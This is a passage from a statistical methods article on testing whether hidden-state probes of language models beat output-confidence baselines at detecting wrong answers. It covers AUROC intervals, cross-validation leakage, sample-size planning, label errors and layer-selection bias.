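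The square-root interval should not replace the test of $\beta_2$, because its lower end is above zero once the estimated lift exceeds about one standard error, and a lift of that size is weak evidence of a gain.

It also assumes weights chosen to maximise the AUROC, whereas logistic regression maximises the likelihood. With logistic weights, the estimated lift can be negative, in which case it has no square root. Heller and colleagues add that the standard error would need an extra term with these weights. According to Michael, large samples need no such adjustment when the logistic model is correctly specified. The square-root interval is therefore a reasonable approximation for a well-fitting logistic model with a few inputs, provided the estimated lift is positive.

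### Reducing the activations to one score

All of these tests assume that the probe contributes one number per example, and that the probe did not train on the examples in the test. An overfitted probe's scores on its own training examples would reproduce the labels, and $\beta_2$ would look hugely significant even if the activations were noise. With enough data, the following procedure avoids this:

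1. Divide the questions into three sets, keeping all answers to a question together.
2. Train the probe on set one, and make every choice about it there, including the layer. Then freeze it.
3. Score the answers in sets two and three. Use them together for the likelihood-ratio or Wald test, since the probe trained on neither.
4. Fit the two logistic regressions on set two alone and freeze them. Compute the lift and its DeLong interval on set three.

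With too few examples for a third set, the square-root interval on set two can replace step 4.

Putting the activations and the baseline's features into one large classifier can lose the information in the baseline's features. With 3,584 activations and three baseline features, the inputs usually need some compression first. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the labels. If every input has the same variance, the three baseline features account for less than 0.1% of the total, so the first 50 components may contain almost nothing of them.

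A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. A baseline feature with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. If 1,000 activations carry the same signal, each needs a weight of only 0.001, and together they add 0.001 to the sum. The penalty therefore favours signals spread across many activations over a signal in one baseline feature. The combined classifier can then score below output confidence alone, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the activations add nothing. Compressing only the activations and leaving the baseline's weights unpenalised prevents this.

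### Cross-validation in small datasets

A study with only 100 wrong answers in total has few to divide among three sets. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, puts the minimum for a reliable assessment at 100 examples of each class, and argues that small studies should use cross-validation or the bootstrap instead of a random split. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into five groups, or folds, trains a probe on four of them, and scores the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been scored. Each example then has an out-of-fold score, meaning a score from a probe that did not train on it.

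This uses the data efficiently, but it makes the uncertainty harder to estimate. One common approach computes the AUROC difference in each fold and runs a t-test on the five values. The t-test assumes that the values are independent, yet any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their examples. If $r$ is the correlation between the fold differences, the t-test understates the variance of their average by a factor of

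$$\frac{1+4r}{1-r}$$

A correlation of 0.2 gives a factor of 2.25, so the standard error is too small by a third and a nominal 5% test gives false positives about 14% of the time. The correlation cannot be estimated from the five values, because luck that raises all of them together looks the same as a real gain. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds makes the t-test worse, because the test then counts the same examples again as if they were new. Whether a gain is significant can also depend on how the examples were randomly split into folds, as a later section shows.

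The other common approach pools all the out-of-fold scores and computes one AUROC. The pooled scores come from five different probes, and each probe depends on the labels in the other folds. As an extreme example, suppose there are ten answers, five of them wrong, and each is left out in turn. The "probe" ignores the activations and outputs the share of wrong answers in its training data. When the omitted answer is wrong, four of the remaining nine are wrong, so the score is 0.44. When it is right, five of the nine are wrong, so the score is 0.56. Every wrong answer scores below every right one, so the AUROC is 0, even though the rule uses no information about the answer being scored.

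Giving every fold the same share of wrong answers removes this effect, as does averaging the AUROCs computed within each fold. Neither makes the scores independent, so the DeLong interval and the tests of $\beta_2$ can still be wrong. This dependence caused the false positives that Zeng and colleagues found with DeLong's test.

Measuring a lift adds another way for information to leak between folds. Suppose a researcher computes out-of-fold probe scores for the whole dataset, fits the combined model on folds two to five, and tests it on fold one. The probes that scored folds two to five all had fold one in their training data, so its labels have influenced the combined model. To avoid this, the researcher can run a second cross-validation within folds two to five to get probe scores for fitting the combined model, then retrain the probe on all four folds to score fold one. The researcher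 also has to choose the layer, and fit any rescaling or compression of the activations, using only the training folds.

### Running the whole pipeline on noise

A researcher can measure the error rate of such a procedure, rather than derive it, by running the procedure on data that contain no signal. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, did this for probes that detect gender, race, religion or age in the hidden states of six open models. They scored each dataset by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all sentences built from one template in the same fold. They repeated this with five random seeds that changed the folds and averaged the five pooled AUROCs.

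They then replaced the activations with random numbers unrelated to the labels and kept everything else the same. Any detection was now a false positive. They ran 1,000 such datasets in most settings, and tried three versions of a one-sided test at the 5% level. The textbook standard deviation of a chance-level AUROC, with $m$ examples in one class and $n$ in the other, is

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

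For 150 examples of each class, $\sigma_0$ is 0.033. The middle column gives the AUROC that would count as a detection at that size.

| Standard deviation used in the test | AUROC needed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_0/\sqrt5$, treating the five seeds as independent | 0.525 | 22–32% |
| $\sigma_0$ | 0.555 | 7–11% |
| $1.4\,\sigma_0$ | 0.577 | 2–4% |

The five seeds reuse the same sentences, so averaging them does not provide five times as much data. Even when the seeds are not counted as extra data, cross-validation made the AUROC vary 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the textbook formula predicts. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the standard deviation by 1.4 and applied this stricter test to their real results. It removed 14 of the 176 detections on the curves of AUROC against the share of sentences that mention a group, all where that share was 10% or less.

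One setting drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so some appeared more than once. In that setting, the false-positive rate was 12% even with the wider standard deviation, and 37% when the test treated the seeds as independent. The factor of 1.4 is therefore specific to the pipeline and data used. It also applies to the AUROC of a single probe tested against chance, so a study of the lift needs its own noise runs.

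Real activations usually overlap with output confidence, so a null that keeps this overlap is better for testing a lift than pure noise. One such null adapts the permutation test by Seshan and colleagues. The researcher sorts the answers into narrow bands of output confidence and shuffles the activations among the answers within each band. This roughly preserves the relation between activations and confidence but breaks any further link to the labels. The researcher then reruns the entire pipeline on each shuffled dataset, from choosing the layer to computing the lift, to see how large a lift arises by chance. The formula from the paired permutation test gives the p-value, but again no interval for the size of the lift. When questions have several answers, the shuffle has to move each question's activations as a block.

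### One trained probe or the training method

DeLong's interval on held-out data applies only to the specific probe that was trained. A claim about the training method requires a wider interval that also accounts for variation from the choice of training examples and seed.

Suppose that sampling the test set gives the AUROC difference a standard error of 0.03, that changing the training set moves the true difference by 0.02, and that changing the seed moves it by 0.01. Treating these as independent, the standard errors are:

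| Claim and design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One trained probe | 0.030 |
| The method, from one training set and one seed | 0.037 |
| The method, from one training set and an average over five seeds | 0.036 |
| The method, from ten separate training sets with one seed each | 0.031 |

Averaging over seeds helps little here because all five probes learn from the same training examples. Using ten training sets helps more, but the standard error can't fall below 0.030 without more test examples.

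Many papers report the standard deviation across seeds as the error bar, which can be far too small. Hai and Li obtained AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 from 300 sentences when 30% of the sentences mentioned a demographic group, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.004 to 0.015. But an AUROC of 0.70 from 150 examples of each class has a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling alone. They note that the error bars on their curves reflect only the re-splitting of one dataset.

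With enough data, researchers can get an interval for the method, not just for one trained probe. For example, they can divide 3,000 questions into ten blocks of 300, train a new probe with a new seed on 200 questions from each block, and test it on the other 100. No two blocks share a question, so the ten AUROC differences are independent and an ordinary t-interval is valid. The interval describes probes trained on 200 questions, which may be worse than a probe trained on 2,000. Researchers with only 300 questions cannot do this, so their interval supports a claim only about the probe they trained.

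## Calculating the sample size

A team can calculate how many labelled answers it needs before collecting any, using formulas that predict the standard error from the expected AUROCs and the number of answers in each class. DeLong's method can't be used at this stage because it estimates the standard error from the collected scores and labels.

### The standard error of one AUROC

The usual formula comes from medical imaging. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the variance for $m$ wrong answers, $n$ right ones and a true AUROC of $A$ as

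$$\text{Var}(\hat A)=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong answers both score above one random right answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random wrong answer scores above two random right ones. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape has little effect on the standard error at a given AUROC. They therefore used exponential distributions, for which

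$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Hanley and McNeil's formula has nearly the same structure as DeLong's. In a large sample, $Q_1-A^2$ is the variance of the right answers' placement values and $Q_2-A^2$ is the variance of the wrong answers'. DeLong's method measures these variances, while Hanley and McNeil predict them from the AUROC.

For an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643, and 100 answers of each class give a standard error of 0.034. Much smaller tests give imprecise estimates. In the physics study, Mishra and colleagues also froze a probe and tested it on 15 problem families built after its training. Ten of these families were sensitive and five were not, which makes 50 pairs. The probe ordered 41 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.820. The formula gives a standard error of 0.11, and the interval runs from 0.60 to above 1. Within the two types of problem,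 the probe ordered 4 of 6 pairs and 11 of 16 pairs correctly. Mishra and colleagues say that both groups are too small to give a precise AUROC.

### From the standard error to the sample size

For two detectors that score the same answers, the standard error of the AUROC difference is

$$\text{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\text{SE}_P^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_P\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. It is high if a test set that happens to flatter the probe also tends to flatter the baseline.

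A two-sided 5% test finds a gain when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Estimates scatter around the true gain, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the true gain must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With $n$ answers in each class and $v=Q_1+Q_2-2A^2$, the variance of one AUROC is close to $v/n$. Solving for $n$ gives

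$$n=\frac{7.85\left(v_B+v_P-2r\sqrt{v_Bv_P}\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain to detect and 7.85 is the square of 2.80 (before rounding).

With a baseline of 0.75, a probe of 0.80 and $r=0.5$, $v_B$ is 0.1179 and $v_P$ is 0.0978, so the bracket is 0.1083. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by $0.05^2$ gives 340 answers of each class, or 680 in all. The table gives the number per class for other gains over the same baseline.

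| Gain in AUROC | $r=0$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 152 | 107 | 78 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 677 | 475 | 340 | 205 |
| 0.03 | 1,950 | 1,370 | 980 | 590 |
| 0.02 | 4,470 | 3,130 | 2,240 | 1,340 |

Detecting a gain of 0.05 takes more than three times as much data at $r=0$ as at $r=0.7$. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more data. A gain of the same size is easier to detect when the baseline is better. At $r=0.5$, detecting a gain from 0.85 to 0.90 takes about 200 answers per class, while detecting one from 0.65 to 0.70 takes about 445.

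Hanley and McNeil's table lists 565 cases per class for comparing AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80. That number is for a one-sided test in which each detector scores a separate set of cases, and they warn that it does not apply to a paired comparison. Their formula also differs slightly from the one used here because it sets the threshold for significance using the variance under equal AUROCs. Adapted to a paired, two-sided test at $r=0.5$, it gives 361 instead of 340.

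Grolleau and colleagues criticise the common rule of thumb of using at least 100 cases of each class, because it can make a test set too small or needlessly large. With 100 cases of each and $r=0.5$, a comparison against a baseline of 0.75 has 80% power only for gains of about 0.09 or more.

All these numbers are for independent test answers and exclude the data needed to train the probe. If some answers share a question, the required number of test answers increases by a factor equal to the design effect. Choosing among many versions of the probe increases it further.

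### When wrong answers are rare

With unequal classes, the same formula gives the number of wrong answers if $v$ becomes

$$v=(Q_2-A^2)+\frac{m}{n}(Q_1-A^2)$$

for each detector, where $m/n$ is the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. For a gain from 0.75 to 0.80 at $r=0.5$, the requirements are:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers needed | Total answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 340 | 680 |
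| 30% | 280 | 940 |
| 20% | 265 | 1,320 |
| 10% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 245 | 4,870 |

The evaluation would need about 240 wrong answers even with an unlimited number of right ones, and the total number of answers needed is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate.

These figures depend more on the assumption of exponential distributions than the earlier ones do. That assumption gives wrong answers more widely spread scores than right answers, so their placement values also vary more. If right answers have the wider spread instead, the 250 wrong answers in the 10% row fall to about 130. Bell curves with equal spread give about 185. With classes of equal size, the choice of distribution hardly matters, since bell curves give 331 per class instead of 340. A team that knows nothing about its score distributions should plan for 250.

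A large total need not require much computing if a program can mark the answers automatically. A team can mark thousands, then run the probe only on the wrong answers and a random subset of the right ones. Randomly dropping right answers does not bias the AUROC, because it compares wrong answers with right ones. With two right answers for each wrong one, 290 wrong and 580 right answers are enough. Choosing harder questions to raise the error rate is riskier, because the probe may do better or worse on them than on the questions it will be used for.

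### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

A pilot study can supply $r$. The team scores a small labelled set with both detectors and runs DeLong's method, which gives both variances and the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard errors gives $r$. When a paper reports all three standard errors but no correlation, a reader can rearrange the formula for the paired standard error:

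$$r=\frac{\text{SE}_P^2+\text{SE}_B^2-\text{SE}_\Delta^2}{2\,\text{SE}_P\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The correlation between AUROCs can also be estimated from the correlation between the scores themselves. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), has a table for this conversion, which assumes the scores follow bell curves. The AUROC correlation is usually somewhat lower than the score correlation, as in Shu and Zou's simulations.

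A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of $r$. If 50 answers of each class give an $r$ of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.35 and 0.65. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would take 440 answers per class at the low end of that range and 240 at the high end, so planning for the low end is safer. Shu and Zou suggest setting $r$ to zero if nothing is known about it, but warn that this can greatly overstate the sample size needed. Their example, which compares two ways of analysing heart scans, needs 127 patients at $r=0.8$ and 434 at $r=0$.

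The gain in the formula should be the margin, not the gain seen in the pilot. In a pilot with 50 answers of each class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.047, so a true gain of 0.05 can easily appear as 0.10. A team that planned for a gain of 0.10 would collect 78 answers per class and have only 27% power to detect the true gain of 0.05.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Simulation tests the plan with the same analysis that the team will run on the real data:

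1. Choose the number of wrong and right answers.
2. Draw a pair of scores for each answer, one from the probe and one from the baseline, using bell curves with the expected AUROCs and correlation.
3. Run the paired DeLong test and record whether it is significant.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

For the gain from 0.75 to 0.80, wrong answers should score an average of 0.954 standard deviations higher than right ones on the baseline, and 1.190 higher on the probe. A correlation of just under 0.6 between baseline and probe scores within each class gives an $r$ of about 0.5. With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about two percentage points.

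The web tool by Grolleau and colleagues runs such simulations. It can also draw answers with replacement from a pilot, in samples as large as the planned study, which preserves the real distribution of the scores. Grolleau and colleagues tried both options on two models that predict deaths in intensive care, assuming that 20% of patients die. Resampling a pilot in which the models had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80 gave a required sample of 590 patients for 80% power. Simulating scores with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.78 gave 770.

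These totals are not a reliable guide for probe studies. The tool's default score correlation is 0.9, which may suit two models that predict the same outcome from similar medical records. If the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the formula above would give about 3,400 patients instead of 770. The weakness of resampling a pilot is that it treats the pilot's observed gain as the true one.

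Simulation is most useful where no simple formula exists. For clustered data, the team can resample whole questions from a pilot. If the team is measuring a lift, it can refit the combined classifier in every repetition.

### The physics study

Mishra and colleagues found that the probe scored 0.033 higher than fitted entropy on 135 families, with an interval of −0.074 to +0.141 and a standard error of about 0.055. Multiplying that standard error by 2.80 gives about 0.15, the smallest true gain the study had 80% power to detect.

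They write that a larger panel would settle the comparison. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so a true gain of 0.033 would take about

$$135\times\left(\frac{2.80\times0.055}{0.033}\right)^2\approx2{,}900$$

families for 80% power. (This is a calculation made here from their interval, as are the other sample sizes and correlations below.) Their whole benchmark has 155 families. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would take nearly 1,300. These totals also assume that the new families are as independent as the old ones, which would require many new problem templates.

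The required sample is so large partly because the two detectors' results are only weakly correlated. The probe's interval implies a standard error of 0.042, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.043 for entropy. The standard error of the difference is 0.055, so the correlation $r$ between the two estimates is only about 0.16. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 would have given a sample size of about 1,700 families, which is too few.

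The study came much closer to showing that hidden states add information. Mishra and colleagues combined nine measurements that use no activations, including entropy, answer log-probability and prompt length, and got an AUROC of 0.705. Adding the hidden states raised it by 0.067 to 0.772, and the interval for this increase runs from −0.001 to +0.137. The increase has a standard error of 0.035, well below the 0.055 for the direct comparison, because the combined classifier shares nine inputs with its baseline. The implied $r$ is about 0.66. If the true increase is 0.067, the study had a little under 50% power to detect it, and about 290 families would give 80% power.

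But that lift probably overstates the probe's advantage. The nine measurements together have a lower AUROC than fitted entropy alone, most likely because 135 families are too few to fit nine weights well. The full combination beats entropy alone by 0.045 instead of 0.067, and Mishra and colleagues give no interval for the 0.045 difference.

### Claims against probes

Showing that output confidence beats a probe requires the same evidence as showing the reverse. Roy and colleagues compared the two on 500 trivia questions per model and reported no intervals for the differences. The table below uses their AUROCs and accuracies for the five models on which output confidence did better. The last column gives the 95% interval from Hanley and McNeil's formula at $r=0.5$. It shows a range because the result depends on which class has the more widely spread scores.

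| Model | Rarer class | Lead of confidence | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 105 right | 0.043 | ±0.05 to 0.06 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 167 right | 0.023 | ±0.04 to 0.05 |
| GPT-2 XL | 147 right | 0.025 | ±0.05 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 right | 0.101 | ±0.04 to 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 180 wrong | 0.081 | ±0.04 to 0.05 |

The leads on the two largest models would be significant even at $r=0$. The other three comparisons are unresolved. On Pythia-410M, the 0.043 lead would be significant only if $r$ were above about 0.66 to 0.75. At $r=0.5$, a study would need roughly 1,500 to 2,000 questions to detect a lead of that size with 80% power.

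Each probe score is the best of several token positions, so output confidence may lead the probes by more than the table shows. Roy and colleagues also scored the probes by cross-validation, which adds variation that the formula for these intervals leaves out.

One paper states that 500 questions gave enough power to compare probes at different token positions. On Qwen2.5-7B, its probe's AUROC was 0.029 higher before the first output token than four tokens later, with a p-value of 0.038 from a t-test on five folds. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 3,300 questions if the correlation between the two probes were $r=0.5$. Two probes on the same model may be more strongly correlated, but even $r=0.8$ would require about 1,300.

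### Planning for a precise interval

A study with 80% power to detect a gain of 0.05 may still leave the size of the gain very uncertain. With 340 answers of each class, the confidence interval extends 0.035 on each side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 0.02 on each side takes about 1,040 answers of each class.

Shu and Zou instead base the sample size on the lower end of the interval. The team chooses a value that the lower end should exceed and the desired probability that it does, which Shu and Zou call the assurance. Suppose the true gain is 0.05 and the team wants the lower end to be above 0.02. For small gains, the method amounts to replacing $\Delta$ in the sample-size formula with the difference between these values, 0.03. At $r=0.5$ and 80% assurance, the team needs about 940 examples per class.

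A common shortcut is to choose the sample size using the interval's average width, which would give about 460 examples per class here. The lower end of the interval would then average 0.02, so the study would miss its target about half the time. Shu and Zou confirmed this by simulating detectors with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.7 and strongly correlated scores. The lower end exceeded its target of 0.15 in 49% of simulations with 218 examples in all, and in 82% with 446.

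If the probe is really no better than the baseline, about 370 answers per class give an 80% chance that the whole interval lies below 0.05, which would rule out a gain of that size. The hardest case is a true gain of 0.025, halfway between no gain and the 0.05 margin. It then takes about 1,420 answers per class to have an 80% chance of showing either that the gain is above zero or that it is below 0.05. With a true gain of 0.025 and only a few hundred answers, a study will usually be inconclusive.

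### Planning to show that a probe is no worse

For a probe meant to replace repeated sampling, $\Delta$ in the sample-size formula becomes the expected difference in AUROC (probe minus repeated sampling) plus the margin. If both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75, $r$ is 0.5 and the margin is 0.03, then $\Delta$ is 0.03 and the study needs about 1,030 answers per class. If the probe is worse by 0.01, $\Delta$ falls to 0.02 and the study needs about 2,300. Showing that a probe matches a baseline to within the margin can therefore take far more data than showing that a probe is better when its AUROC is 0.05 higher.

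Tempest-Walters gives a worked plan of this kind for two classifiers that use no activations. One would read a short structured summary of a conversation between an expert and an AI system, and the other would read the full text. The study would aim to show that using the summary lowers AUROC by less than 0.05 when detecting answers that break policy or lack evidence. It would need about 500 conversations for 80% power, assuming an AUROC of 0.80, $r=0.80$, 30% positive cases and a one-sided 5% test. The plan allows for 800 conversations if the classifiers perform worse than expected.

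Hanley and McNeil's formula gives only about 270 conversations under the same assumptions. (A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.645, so 7.85 becomes 6.18.) The planned 500 leaves room for error, since it would be enough even if $r$ were as low as 0.63. At $r=0.5$, a more cautious guess for a probe and output confidence, the formula gives about 680.

The 500 conversations must all be test data. Tempest-Walters sets aside 20% of the conversations for the final test and says this set needs its own power calculation. If the whole collection had only 500 conversations, the final test would have 100, about 30 of them positive, and its power would be about 45%.

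### Label errors

So far the calculations have assumed correct labels. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong. A random pair with one answer from each labelled class is then of one of three kinds. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are correct, and the detector orders the pair correctly with probability $A$. With probability $ab$ both are incorrect, and the probability of a correct-looking order is $1-A$. Otherwise both answers really belong to the same class, and the order is a coin toss. Adding these up gives the AUROC that the study would measure:

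$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-a-b)A+\frac{a+b}{2}$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general version of this result. The second term is the same for both detectors, so it cancels when one AUROC is subtracted from the other, and mislabelling multiplies the difference by $1-a-b$. If 10% of each labelled class is mislabelled, AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 become 0.70 and 0.74, and the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

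The shrinkage alone multiplies the required sample by $1/0.8^2$, an increase of about 56%. AUROCs closer to 0.5 also have larger standard errors, which brings the total increase to about 85%, so the study needs about 630 answers per class instead of 340. Dividing the measured gain by 0.8 corrects its size on average, but it also divides the standard error by 0.8, so it recovers none of the lost power.

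Label errors shrink the measured gain more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 10% of 2,500 answers are wrong, and a grader judges 95% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. It labels about 350 answers wrong, but about 112 of them are really right. That makes $a$ 0.32 and $b$ 0.006, so a true gain of 0.05 shrinks to 0.034, and the shrinkage alone more than doubles the required sample. Checking the 350 flagged answers by hand would remove nearly all of this shrinkage and take much less work than labelling thousands more answers.

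The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores within each true class. Automatic graders may violate this assumption, for example by accepting wrong answers that sound confident. If the model also gave those answers high probabilities, the errors would make output confidence look better than it is, and the probe's measured gain could be too small or even have the wrong sign. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the theory to errors that depend on the example, such as frequent mistakes on borderline cases. No single shrinkage factor covers every such pattern, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the distorted difference more precise. Checking a random sample of labels by hand, including answers on which the probe and output confidence disagree, can show whether the grader's mistakes favour one detector.

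## Correcting for the layers, positions and probe types tried

The sample sizes above are for one comparison planned in advance, but most probe studies make many. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built five types of probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from combinations of two ways of fitting a probe and three ways of pooling tokens. Testing every type at each of the model's 32 layers would give 160 signal variants, or versions of the detector. Doing this for all three behaviours they studied (deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes) would bring the total to 480, and comparing each variant with three baselines would take 1,440 tests. If a team reports only the best of so many results, that result is partly due to luck.

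### What chance alone produces

Suppose a team tests a probe on each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the probes really beats output confidence. If the results were independent, the chance that every p-value stays above 0.05 would be $0.95^{28}=0.24$. The team would therefore have a 76% chance of finding at least one significant difference, and a 51% chance of finding at least one that favours the probe.

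Chance also inflates the size of the best result. The largest of 28 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If each AUROC difference has a standard error of 0.03, the best layer will show a gain of about 0.06 even when the true gain is zero at every layer.

| Independent variants | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Average gain of the best variant |
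|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.035 |
| 28 | 76% | 0.060 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.097 |

Going from 28 variants to 1,000 increases the inflation by only about 60%. Test set size matters more, since four times as many answers would halve every gain in the last column.

Each layer of a real model revises the output of the layer before, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. If the estimated gains of every pair of variants have a correlation of $r$, the inflation is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be if the variants were independent. At $r=0.9$, the 28 layers inflate the best gain by 0.019 instead of 0.060. But distant layers agree less than neighbouring ones, so no single $r$ describes a real model, and researchers have to measure the inflation.

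The bias from picking the best-scoring variant also depends on how much the variants really differ. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will score highest on almost any test set, so picking it adds almost no bias. The bias is greatest when many layers are about equally good and the test set is too small to tell them apart.

### Measured inflation

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect on models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They probed the layers of six models on three benchmarks, both with pretrained weights and with random ones, for 36 cases in all. In each case they compared the best test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. Choosing on validation data lowered the reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. Nearly all of the large drops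 came from the smallest benchmark:

| Benchmark | Validation examples | Test examples | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 157 | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement, scored by accuracy) | 1,152 | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 520 | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The APAVA test examples also come from only four people, so they carry less information than their number suggests.

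In nine of the 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's final output when the layer was chosen on test data, but was worse by more than 0.01 when it was chosen on validation data. For one model on APAVA, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

Luck in picking the layer with the best test score explains only part of these drops. A small validation set can also pick a layer that really is worse, which lowers the score further. The drop also can't be negative, because no layer can beat the best test score. The 0.034 is therefore the score lost by choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data, and the bias in the original score is probably smaller.

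Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report almost no inflation. They trained probes to recognise correct answers to 817 questions and evaluated them with nested cross-validation, which keeps the data for choosing settings apart from the data for scoring. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.005 higher than the nested version on Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower on GPT-2-Large.

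The two studies mostly differ in what they compared. Cho and colleagues compressed the activations, and their appendix lists a search over ten settings for the number of dimensions but no search over layers. They compared the nested score with an ordinary score that used a fixed eight dimensions rather than the best of the ten settings, so the ordinary score needed little correction for selection. The signal was also strong, with AUROCs of about 0.91 on Qwen2-7B, and settings near the best one scored almost the same. Their check supports using eight dimensions but doesn't show that picking the best layer is harmless.

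With enough data, picking the best layer can still inflate a probe's AUROC only slightly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examined three models and three concepts, with 4,000 questions for one of the concepts, and found that the best layer's AUROC was at most 0.006 higher than that of the layer used for its main results. Both AUROCs are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best direction within each layer on the same held-out data.

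A wider search on noisier data produced much more inflation. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B for places where the model's representations of demographic groups match the differences between those groups' survey answers. For groups defined by age and party, the best location had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey data, which fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the location on one part of the data and scored it on another. For race and religion, where the match was weakest, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

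How the layer is chosen can also change a claim about robustness. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* measured the AUROC gap between medical questions in textbook wording and the same material in other styles. The average gap was 0.095 when the best layer was picked separately for each style, and 0.160 when one layer was picked using only textbook questions, as a team would do before seeing data in the other styles.

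### Choosing on validation data

The simplest remedy is to choose one variant using validation data and run only that variant on the test set. The test result then needs no correction for the number of variants compared, whether five or 5,000. If the validation data favors a poor variant, the probe will perform worse, but its test score will still be unbiased.

Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice could not favour their evaluation sets. But cross-validation may not reveal the best layer. For deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, so they had almost no basis for preferring one. They also chose the layer using one type of probe, and they acknowledge that this slightly favours that type when they compare all five. Picking the best of the five types by their scores on an evaluation set also reintroduces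 some selection on that set.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the best layer's AUROC, which it says measures the strongest signal available, not the performance of a procedure for choosing layers. For deployment, it recommends choosing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples and then keeping that layer fixed.

Selection bias matters less when it works against the claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) picked the best layer for each new domain and still found that its probes transferred poorly to some domains. Picking the best layer could only have raised the probes' scores, so it cannot explain the poor transfer.

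### Nested cross-validation

A study with too few answers for a separate validation set can use nested cross-validation. An inner loop chooses the variant and an outer loop scores it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it to choose among eight strengths of the penalty on large weights:

1. Divide the questions into five folds and set one aside.
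2. For each penalty, train a probe on three of the other four folds and score the fourth. Do this four times, so that each of the four folds is scored once.
3. Take the penalty with the highest average AUROC and retrain the probe on all four folds.
4. Score the fold set aside in step 1. Repeat everything for the other four folds.

The same loop can choose the layer, the token position and the type of probe. If there are several answers per question, both loops must keep all the answers to a question on the same side of each split.

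*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows that the procedure fits $K_o(K_iL+1)$ models for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $L$ candidate settings. Trying the eight penalties takes $5\times(4\times8+1)=165$ fits, and trying each penalty at each of 28 layers takes 4,485. That many fits is feasible for linear probes on stored activations, but not for detectors that take hours to train.

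The search may select different layers in different outer folds, so the result describes the whole procedure of searching and training, not a probe on layer 18. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites earlier findings that ordinary cross-validation inflates accuracy most when sample sizes are in the low hundreds, and that nesting removes the inflation but makes the estimate more variable. The nested scores still come from probes trained on overlapping data, so the earlier warnings about intervals from cross-validation apply.

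### Bonferroni and Holm

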